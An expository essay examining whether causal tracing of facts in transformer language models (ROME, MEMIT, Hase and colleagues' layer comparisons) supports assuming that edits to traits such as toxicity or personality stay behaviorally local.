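# Does the causal localization of facts in language models justify assuming that trait edits stay local?

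## The inference from located facts to local trait edits

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs on a chosen subject by altering a small part of the model, without retraining it. Most of the work concerns facts. A researcher picks a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, finds the part of the network that carries it, and changes some weights there so that the model names a different city. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit. Its standard methods are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), and MEMIT, the same group's follow-up, which edits many facts at once.

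Researchers have since tried to do the same with dispositions, meaning tendencies that show across many prompts. Examples include toxicity, truthfulness, a habit of asking needless questions, and personality traits such as agreeableness. They hope that a disposition also has a specific location in the network, and that a change there would leave the rest of the model's behavior as it was. To judge whether the success with facts gives any reason to expect this, we need to know a little about the network and be very careful about what "local" means.

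### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". For each token position the network holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it layer after layer. LLaMA-3-8B, a somewhat larger open model, has 32 layers. One can picture the whole computation as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. At each point of the grid the layer adds two things to the hidden state that came out of the layer before:

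$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. A late layer therefore receives the combined outputs of all earlier layers, and one layer's output can outweigh another's.

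Each attention head moves information between positions by computing how much to draw from each earlier token and copying in a weighted mix. The MLP works on one position at a time and has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a long vector whose entries are the neurons, and the second turns that vector into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a memory of key-value associations, where the neuron vector is the key and the MLP's output is the value it retrieves. (The "keys" and "values" in attention are unrelated.) After the last layer, the network predicts the next token from the hidden state at the final position.

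The weights are the numbers in these matrices. They stay fixed after training, so they are the same for every prompt. The model recomputes the activations, which are the hidden states and neuron values, each time it runs.

### Editing a fact and editing a trait

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object. In Meng and colleagues' example, ROME changes one matrix in one middle MLP layer so that "Space Needle" is associated with Paris instead of Seattle.

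Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, to check factual edits. Each record contains the prompt to edit, two paraphrases, and ten neighborhood prompts about similar subjects that share the true object (for the Space Needle, these would be other things in Seattle). The neighborhood score is the share of those ten prompts on which the edited model still gives the true object a higher probability than the new one. In one example, they edit GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and then prompt it about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model wrongly describes Millikan as an astronomer, and it still does after a ROME edit. After an edit with Knowledge Editor, a rival method, it describes Millikan as working in medicine too.

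Suppose someone wants to make a model more agreeable. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) wrote 180,000 items for these traits, each pairing a short description of a person with a question about a situation. They have a model answer under descriptions from opposite ends of a trait, such as extroverted and introverted, and look for neurons that are active more often at one end than at the other. They test the result on a separate set of about 90 questions per trait. No single answer is correct, and the method succeeds if it shifts how strongly the answers express the trait on average.

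It is also less clear for traits than for facts what lies outside the target of an edit. An edit to the Space Needle's city should clearly not change the model's answer to the Millikan prompt. But if a more agreeable model also concedes arguments more readily, that could be part of the trait or a side effect, and the evaluator has to decide which. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, treat general ability as outside the target and test whether changing a model's personality alters its scores in mathematics and question answering.

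The personality studies also tend to steer activations instead of editing weights. A weight edit changes the stored matrices and persists until someone reverses it. Steering changes activations only while the model runs, so the original model returns as soon as the researcher stops. Deng and colleagues raise some neuron values and suppress others, and they present leaving the parameters unchanged as an advantage. The full name of Zheng and colleagues' method includes "editing", but it too acts only at inference and changes no weights.

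ROME's change to a matrix has a large effect only when the incoming key resembles the one it was built for, whereas the basic version of Zheng and colleagues' method adds the same vector to the chosen neurons whatever the prompt is about. Steering experiments are therefore good evidence on whether a trait's neurons also contribute to other behavior, but weaker evidence on what a selective weight edit at the same neurons would do.

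### Three things called "local"

In causal localization, a researcher alters or restores a component's internal state and checks whether a given output changes. If it does, the researcher concludes that the state carries information the output depends on. For facts, the usual method is causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores one internal state at a time to see which recovers the answer.

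A confined edit changes only a small, chosen part of the network. The term describes only the weights, and one can check whether an edit is confined by counting the weights it changed.

An edit is behaviorally local if it leaves outputs outside the intended target unchanged. Any change in those outputs is spillover. The neighborhood score is one measure of behavioral locality and, like any such measure, it covers only the prompts included in the test.

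An edit confined to one layer can still change behavior beyond its target. As a baseline, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further in the ordinary way) on false facts, restricting the training to one layer. The edits succeeded in 100 percent of cases, but the neighborhood score fell from 83.0 in the unedited model to 10.3, so the model mostly favored the same false answers for neighboring subjects. ROME also changes a single layer of GPT-J, but it kept the score at 78.9. Since both edits are confined to one layer, confinement can't be what makes the ROME edit behaviorally local.

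Much smaller changes can do much more damage. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few individual weights that earlier work had identified in OLMo-1B, a small open model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on a set of four-choice questions fell from about 61 percent to 27 percent, close to chance. Such weights are unusual. The researchers also zeroed weights in five other models, chosen only because they were large, and found no measurable effect.

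ROME itself has produced a case of this kind. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single ROME edits wrecked each of the three models tested. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the collapses mainly to an inconsistency in how ROME's code computed its keys, and a corrected version avoided them. The collapses are therefore poor evidence against ROME's design, but they do show that changing a single matrix can have far-reaching effects when the new values are wrong.

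Changing all of a model's weights can also have a narrow effect. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained all the weights of GPT-2 XL on 10,000 false facts together. The edits succeeded in 98.8 percent of cases, and the score on neighborhood prompts fell only from 78.3 to 74.4. ROME and MEMIT, which change far fewer weights, scored 51.6 and 69.8 on the same task. The effect stayed narrow because the training data also included facts that were supposed to stay unchanged.

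The edits were narrow on the facts tested, but not in every respect. On GPT-J, where the method trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, the fluency score of the generated text dropped sharply, to 352 from the unedited model's 622. Adding Wikipedia text to the training raised it to 609 but slightly weakened the edits.

Confining an edit to fewer weights does seem to help keep its effects local, other things being equal. Gangadhar and Stratos got a better neighborhood score from GPT-J when they trained only layers 3 to 5 than when they updated every layer (80.2 against 72.0). In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 160 places to fine-tune in LLaMA-3-8B, and did the same for two other models. Training a single MLP matrix preserved mathematics, general knowledge and translation better than training a whole layer, and training all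 parameters did so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. The number of weights an edit changes is therefore some guide to how much other behavior will change, but not a guarantee, so a researcher who wants to claim behavioral locality has to measure it.

### The argument in four premises

With the three senses apart, the reasoning that leads from facts to traits looks like this:

1. An identifiable site in the network carries a given fact.
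2. That site is the right place to edit the fact.
3. An edit there leaves other behavior alone, because at that site the fact is separable from whatever else the site carries.
4. Traits resemble facts in these respects.

Therefore a confined edit at a trait's located site should be behaviorally local.

This argument is a reconstruction of the assumptions that trait editing seems to need if fact editing is to count in its favor. Researchers usually leave most of them unsaid, but Meng and colleagues state a version of premise 1 as their "localized factual association hypothesis", which places factual recall in MLP modules, at middle layers, while the network processes the last token of the subject. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, in which case the "site" would be a range of layers rather than a single layer.

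Critics state Premise 2 most plainly. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call it a "reasonable assumption" that one should first localize a behavior to a component and then edit that component. They test this assumption, and their results go against it. In their view, tracing shows where a forward pass carries information, whereas an editor needs to know where best to intervene.

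ROME is designed to satisfy premise 3. Its update forces the layer to return the new value for the subject's key and disturbs the layer's other associations as little as that constraint allows. Whether it succeeds depends on separability, or how distinct the keys are from one another.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the located site is a poor place to edit, an edit elsewhere might still be behaviorally local, provided the target is separable there. If a trait is not separable at its site, better localization doesn't help. One could know exactly which neurons carry agreeableness and still be unable to change it without changing the arithmetic that runs through the same neurons. Premise 4 also combines several claims, since a trait might have an identifiable site but share it with many other functions. If a premise fails, the results with facts give no reason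 to expect trait edits to stay local, though this doesn't show that they spill over. The case for locality would then have to rest on experiments with traits.

### How researchers carry the approach over

The toxicity and personality papers make the step from facts to dispositions in their introductions. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) make it most carefully, in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*. They treat premise 4 as an open question, pointing to the success with factual knowledge and then asking how locate-then-edit might apply to "responsible language generation" and how well it would work in a subjective domain.

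They also note that toxicity is "more pervasive" than a fact and may not break down into subject, relation and object. As a substitute, they split a prompt into chunks, score each chunk with a toxicity classifier, and use the most toxic chunk as the key and the first token of the toxic continuation as the value. MEMIT can run on this pair, but a toxic chunk may not identify anything as well defined as "Space Needle" does.

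The personality papers move from facts to traits more quickly. Deng and colleagues justify working with neurons partly by citing earlier studies, including ROME, as evidence that manipulating neurons can elicit or alter a model's behavior. They place their method in a line of work that includes editing factual knowledge. They also take something like premise 3 from a study of language-specific neurons, which found that deactivating one language's neurons weakened the model's output in that language and had little effect on the others. That result is a precedent for separability in something broader than a single fact, but agreeableness may share far more with the rest of a model's behavior than French does with Chinese.

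Two years later, Zheng and colleagues cite ROME, MEMIT and Deng and colleagues together as methods that achieve "precise intervention" by locating and editing neurons, as though precision with facts were the same as precision with personality. They then object that these methods degrade performance because they modify so many neurons, and propose to locate the personality neurons more strictly and change fewer of them. They still assume that a trait edit will stay local if the site is located precisely enough. They attribute spillover to too loose a search, but the trait may not be separable at that site.

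An earlier paper, *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023), applied several existing model-editing methods to personality traits. It describes itself as the first work to probe the editing of such traits in language models, and it tests the methods on a new benchmark that draws on the Big Five. The methods worked to a degree, but the paper calls the results "not yet satisfactory".

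## How causal tracing locates a fact

Premise 1 was that an identifiable site in the network carries a given fact. Most of the evidence for it comes from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues adapted this method from a general technique for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

### Three runs of one prompt

Hase and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model reads the unaltered prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save every hidden state from this run.

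In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's four tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens at the input to the first layer. The other words stay intact, so the prompt still indicates that a city should come next, but the model has lost most of its information about the subject. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The third run uses the same noised input, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one they saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from one clean state and many damaged ones. The researchers repeat this for every combination of token and layer, which means 252 restorations for nine tokens and GPT-J's 28 layers.

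The tracing effect of the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the gain in probability that its restoration brings:

$$\text{effect}(i,l) = p_{\text{restored}}(i,l) - p_{\text{noised}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the correct object, here "Seattle". To compare facts, researchers divide this gain by the amount that the noise took away:

$$\text{normalized effect}(i,l) = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(i,l) - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

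A value of 0 means that the restoration did nothing, and 1 means that it fully recovered the original probability. If restoring one state hypothetically raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.60, the effect would be 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599, and the normalized effect would be 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. The division matters because models assign much higher probabilities to some facts than to others. A gain of 0.05 restores nearly all of the probability for a fact that the clean model gives 0.06, but very little of it for the Space Needle fact.

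### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL could complete, using ten samples of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 percent to about 8.5 percent. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half the loss.

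They also found strong effects in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This late site is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from the final state at that token, so restoring that state automatically restores the answer. The early site, at the subject, was the new finding because it occurs several words before the model has to produce the answer.

Restoring MLP and attention outputs separately tests which modules were responsible. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

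The best evidence for the MLPs' role comes from a variation on the third run. The researchers again restored a clean state at the subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run, so the restored state could not change them. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between low and high layers. Restoring a low-layer state therefore helps only through its effect on the MLPs above it, while higher-layer states already contain the results of that MLP processing.

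Meng and colleagues base their localized factual association hypothesis on these results. They add that attention in higher layers takes what the middle-layer MLPs retrieve and copies it to the end of the prompt.

The pattern depends little on the details of the noise, provided the noise is strong. The researchers used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. When the two standard deviations were equal, the noise degraded the answer so little that there was hardly anything to restore. The researchers also found the early site in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, although attention in the first layers played a more visible role there.

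### Replication in diffusion models

All of these models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. That constraint alone could explain the early site, since the last subject token is the first position at which the model has seen the subject's full name. Masked diffusion models do not have this constraint. They learn to fill in masked tokens from the context on both sides, and they generate text by starting from a fully masked answer and revealing it in steps.

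Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two autoregressive models of matching size and depth, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the diffusion models, they appended a block of masked tokens to the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first masked position. Tracing found the same two sites in all four models: MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, and attention in the upper layers at the answer position. Dream's agreement with the autoregressive models is weaker evidence than LLaDA's, because Dream's developers initialized it from Qwen's weights, while LLaDA's trained theirs from scratch.

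The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Tracing tends to give sharper results for facts that a model is confident about, so Park and Jo checked whether the diffusion models were less confident. They compared each pair of models on facts to which both gave similar clean probabilities, and the diffusion model's peak was still weaker at every level of confidence. They conclude that both kinds of model recall facts at the same place, but recall is more distributed in diffusion models. The concentration of a fact at one site therefore seems to depend partly on how the model was trained.

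The researchers also disabled MLPs to test whether the model needs them to produce the answer. Restoring a state tests only whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. Both tests pointed to the same layers at the last subject token.

### How narrow the site is

These results support locating a fact within a general region of the model. The locate-then-edit approach also requires choosing which layers to change for a particular fact, and the traces are a much less definite guide to that choice.

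Part of the vagueness comes from the method. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the module's output in ten adjacent layers at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window. The MLP peak they report at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL reflects the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

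The size of the window also affects where the peak appears. Hase and colleagues point out that a ten-layer window gets cut off at the edges of the network, so the reading for layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, while the reading for layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. This alone gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers below it. As they shrank the window, the peaks of many facts moved toward the first and last layers.

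Averages over many facts also hide how much single facts differ. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, using windows of five layers. ROME and MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but a "substantial fraction" of the facts peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Only 74 of the 652 facts were concentrated, which the researchers defined as having at most three other layers reach half of the maximum effect. That count probably understates how concentrated facts are, because neighboring windows share four of their five layers, which spreads even a sharp effect across several windows.

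In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues could usually find a run of ten MLP layers that nearly restored the answer to a single prompt. The probability of the correct answer rose to 23.6 percent on average, compared with 27.0 percent in the clean run. When they used the same token position and window for all prompts, the best choice reached only 15.0 percent. Some of that gap is due to chance, since choosing the best of many windows for each prompt also selects for random variation. The rest suggests that many facts are carried by a stretch of layers, but that the stretch differs from fact to fact.

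The decisive token can differ too. It is "Windows" for recalling the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", and "Mitsubishi" for recalling the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In another example, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict that a person played the piano from the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt. Tracing can find only information that comes from the subject, because the noise is added only there. Whatever the model infers from the other words is unaffected by the noise and doesn't show up as an effect.

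A single fact can even move when the wording changes. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for exploring edits interactively, and they used it to trace two facts in GPT-2 XL under several phrasings:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
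| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

These few cases come from a demonstration. Benz and colleagues say that other facts behaved similarly, that the results tended to fall in one region of the model, and that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because if the tool restores ten layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues did, the windows around layers 12, 16 and 20 all contain layers 16 and 17. Still, anyone picking a single layer for the Eiffel Tower would pick a different one for each phrasing.

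The result of a trace also depends on the kind of recall. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* compares prompts that ask for a fact about a subject with prompts that only need the end of a common phrase. In both cases attention moves information from the early tokens to the last one, but on average it does so in different layers. A trace of a common phrase is therefore a poor guide to where the model recalls a fact, even if the two prompts look alike.

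Premise 1 is well supported if "site" means a band of early-to-middle MLP layers, usually at the last token of the subject, but poorly supported if it means one layer that holds one fact. The first, weaker reading fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it is less useful for finding where a particular item is stored.

### Carrying information and storing it

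Even a perfectly precise trace would locate an activation, but an edit has to change weights. This difference is easy to miss because activations and weights are both identified by layer number.

The hidden state is a running sum, so if restoring it at layer 15 brings back "Seattle", this shows only that the information needed for "Seattle" was present by that layer. Any of the earlier layers could have added it. The state might not contain the answer yet. It might only identify the subject clearly enough for MLPs in later layers to retrieve the answer. The freezing experiment shows that this happens with states in the lowest layers.

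Restoring an MLP's output tests that layer's weights more directly than restoring the whole hidden state, because the layer's own matrices produced the output. But the output also depends on the input, which in the clean run came from the layers below. If an MLP only amplified a signal for "Seattle" from an earlier layer, restoring its output would help the answer as much as if the MLP had retrieved the city from its own weights. The ten-layer windows make these two cases even harder to distinguish because they restore ten MLP outputs together.

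Tracing locates a fact at a particular token and layer, but a layer's weights are the same at every token. The matrix that processes "le" at the end of "Space Needle" also processes "of" at the end of the prompt, and every token of every other text. "The last subject token" therefore identifies a moment when the matrix receives a certain input, rather than a part of the matrix.

Meng and colleagues treated storage in the middle MLPs as a hypothesis that their traces did not prove, and they tested it by changing the weights there. However, a successful edit shows only that changing those weights can change the answer, and Hase and colleagues found that a fact's trace barely predicts which layer is best to edit.

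### The objection to "knowledge neurons"

Another criticism concerns what the located site contains. The knowledge neuron thesis holds that a model's MLP weights store facts as a key-value memory, and ROME assumes one version of it. Dai and colleagues proposed an earlier version in 2022 that traces a fact to two to five neurons. They score each neuron by how strongly the answer's probability responds as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value, then keep the neurons that score highly across many prompts for the same fact.

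In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They ran it on BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for a singular pairing. By the measures researchers use for facts, grammatical number was about as localized as facts are, and in the same top layers of the model.

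Niu and colleagues then set the plural neuron to zero. The probability of plural words such as "several" and "both" fell, although the search had used only the four original words. The probability of "scattered" also fell. "Scattered" is not a plural word ("scattered rioting" is grammatical), but it appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar. The intervention was also weak, reversing at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices in the tests they report for such agreement.

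Causal tracing gave them a similar result. They could not distinguish the early and late sites when they traced grammatical agreement, or in many traces of facts. They also found that ROME's edits did not carry over to closely related statements. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made "lawyer" the answer for whom to see about a toothache, the model still answered "dentist" for "tooth pain". They think the MLPs hold "token expression patterns", or associations between words, which fall short of knowledge because the model does not apply them consistently.

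Meng and colleagues list as a limitation of ROME that its edits work in only one direction. They take this to mean that the model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". On this reading, the Ottawa example shows that the network stores what a person would call one fact in smaller units, each of which could still have its own site. The toothache example is harder to explain this way, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing. But it fits how ROME works, because the method computes its key from the subject's tokens, so a different name for the same thing can produce a different key.

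For premise 1, the objection bears more on what the site carries than on whether the site exists. Tracing locates the model's tendency to follow a certain subject and relation with a certain word. That tendency fits the definition of a fact as a triple, but it is much less than an understanding of where the Space Needle is.

The grammar results also bear on traits. Grammatical number appears in countless sentences, so it is more like a disposition than a fact about one building, yet the search still traced it to single neurons. A broad tendency can evidently have a small identifiable site, at least by this measure. But a ROME edit aimed at agreement did not change the tendency. When Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to follow "the authors" with "is" instead of "are", the error appeared with "the authors" but did not extend to "the pilots".

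## Whether the located layer is the best layer to edit

Premise 2 was that the right place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it. Meng and colleagues supported this by averaging edit success and tracing effects at each layer over many facts. Both were highest in early-to-middle layers. But individual facts trace to widely different layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a particular fact, a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than one that traces to layer 18.

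### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. They used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for this model, based on averaged traces.

Their main measure of success is the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

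$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes the model's location for the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. If the edit raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.90, the score would be 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.90.

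The researchers compared this score with the fact's normalized tracing effect at the same layer, using the largest effect across tokens. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, so facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

They also ran regressions on all the layers together and compared their R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that each regression accounts for. A regression that used only the edit layer had an R² of 0.947, and one that used only the tracing effect had an R² of 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, even though this regression let the relationship between tracing effect and rewrite score differ from layer to layer. Once the researchers knew which layer they had edited, the tracing effect added almost nothing to their ability to predict how well the edit had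 worked.

The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of factual questions, and with tracing windows of ten layers instead of five. Tracing only at the last subject token made no difference, and neither did a different localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

Tracing predicted edit success no better for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. For those facts, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. Tracing should have predicted success better for them if the problem were that most facts are so spread out that an edit at any layer reaches part of what the model has stored.

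### How much tracing could have explained

ROME's edits almost always succeeded, which limits what these numbers can show. Its average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, nothing can predict success well, and a few poor edits can determine the sign of a correlation. The −0.13 is therefore weak evidence that tracing misleads an editor. When Hase and colleagues repeated the layer-6 comparison with the unscaled measures from the original ROME work, the correlation was −0.006.

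The last layer is a special case. ROME changes an MLP's output at the last subject token and relies on attention in later layers to carry the change to the end of the prompt. No layers come after layer 28, so an edit there has almost no way to reach the answer. The reported figures fit this explanation. The regression on edit layer has a root-mean-square error of 0.073, which together with its R² gives the total variance of the rewrite scores:

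$$\frac{0.073^2}{1 - 0.947} \approx 0.10$$

One layer in nine can produce almost all of that variance only if its average score is more than 0.9 below the others, which puts it close to zero. The R² of 0.947 therefore mostly reflects ROME's failure at layer 28 and is little help in choosing among layers 1 to 25.

It is fairer to ask how much tracing explains of the variation that the edit layer leaves over. For ROME's rewrite scores, only 5.3 percent was left over, and tracing accounted for about a fiftieth of that. Other editing methods left much more. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training with a limit on how far any weight can move. They also scored the edits on paraphrases of the prompt, where the results varied more. The last column here is the gain from adding tracing, divided by what the edit layer alone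 left unexplained:

| Method and score | R², edit layer only | R², layer and tracing | Share of the remainder that tracing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 0.947 | 0.948 | 1.9% |
| MEMIT, rewrite | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, rewrite | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning five layers, rewrite | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.9% |
| ROME, paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.303 | 3.3% |
| MEMIT, paraphrase | 0.246 | 0.269 | 3.1% |

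Tracing explains very little of the remaining variation, although there is plenty to explain. The small gains in explained variation don't necessarily favor the located layer, because negative relationships also contribute to them. For ROME, the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

Noise in the traces could still be hiding a real relationship. Benz and colleagues found that the traced layer of a fact can shift with the wording of the prompt, and such errors weaken any correlation. A hidden relationship would be a reason to look for a better localization method, but it wouldn't help someone who has to choose a layer from current traces.

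### Editing problems closer to tracing

A standard edit is quite different from a trace. The edit replaces a true answer with a false one on a clean prompt, whereas tracing recovers the true answer on a prompt with a noised subject. Hase and colleagues wondered whether this mismatch explained their result, so they designed four variants of the editing problem that share more with tracing. They ran each with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning on one or five layers. The table gives the largest gain in R² that tracing brought with any of the four methods, using their Madrid example:

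| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard edit) | Clean | Raise "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Raise whatever the model answers when the subject is noised | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Lower "Spain" | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Raise "Spain" | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Noised | Raise "Spain" | 0.032 |

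Tracing was nearly useless for choosing where to erase a fact. Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising case, because deleting an old association would seem to require finding it, while a new one might be added almost anywhere.

Only Fact Forcing showed a clear positive relationship, and only with fine-tuning. Adding the tracing results raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666 when five layers were fine-tuned, and from 0.697 to 0.724 when one was. The gains were below 0.01 with ROME and MEMIT. The relationship seems to depend on the noised subject, because Fact Amplification, which has the same target and aim but uses a clean prompt, did not clearly show it.

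Hase and colleagues leave open the deeper reasons why even Fact Forcing gains only about 3 percent, but one difference between tracing and fine-tuning probably matters. Tracing restores a state that the model computed in the clean run, so its effect depends on what that layer normally contributes. Fine-tuning can use any weight change that produces "Spain", including one that makes the layer give an output it would never have produced by itself. Two layers with very different tracing effects can therefore be equally good places to edit. The researchers conclude that, even for Fact Forcing, it is better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an MLP in the early-to-middle layers.

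That advice still leaves a use for tracing, since ROME's default layer came from averaged traces. Tracing many facts may well lead to a good general choice of layer. But for these methods and models, the experiments rule out using one fact's trace to choose a better layer for that fact.

### Choice of layer and spillover

The rewrite score doesn't measure whether an edit stayed local. In their appendix, Hase and colleagues repeat the regressions with a version of the neighborhood score, which measures how much the edit changes the probability of the false answer, in either direction, on prompts about similar subjects. A score of 1 means no change.

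For standard ROME edits, R² was 0.011 with the edit layer alone, 0.003 with the tracing effect alone, and 0.015 with both. Across all the editing problems and methods, tracing added at most 0.02 to R². Editing a fact at the layer where its tracing effect was strongest therefore did not make the edit noticeably more local. This result counts directly against the expectation that editing at a located site will limit side effects.

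The edit layer hardly mattered for neighboring facts either. If edits at layer 28 barely change the model, they should leave neighboring facts almost untouched, yet that layer doesn't stand out. The average spillover at the other layers must therefore be small compared with how much it varies from edit to edit. Most of that variation must come from something other than depth, such as how closely the neighbors resemble the edited subject.

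Besides affecting neighboring subjects, an edit can damage the model's other knowledge of the edited subject, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. In their example, editing an island's location leads the model to treat the island as a university campus. To measure this, Hase and colleagues prompted the unedited model with each subject's name followed by "is a" and saved five continuations. They then checked how much worse the edited model was at predicting those texts.

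On this measure, edits to later layers generally did less damage, while the other scores were mostly better for edits to earlier layers. When the researchers included this measure in the overall average, the differences between layers shrank and the best results shifted toward the middle of the network. So the best layer to edit depends partly on which side effects an editor wants to avoid. A trace measures only how well the original answer is restored, so it can't help with that choice.

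### Why edits work at other layers

It is still puzzling that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. Hase and colleagues offer this hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough addition to the hidden state at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. The edited layer could come before or after the layers that normally supply the answer. ROME would then add a new association that outweighs the old one, which may remain in the weights.

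The researchers note that their idea seems to conflict with earlier work, which found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. That finding suggests that it matters where information enters the hidden state. One possible explanation is that a layer's ordinary outputs may suit only one depth, whereas ROME optimizes its new output for the layer it edits.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) provide some indirect evidence about what an edit adds. They used MEMIT to edit facts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and examined the results with a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for a model's MLPs that breaks their computation into many features. The transcoder was trained on the unedited model. A score for how well it stood in for the MLPs fell by about 0.3 at the median on prompts about the edited fact, but barely changed on neighborhood prompts.

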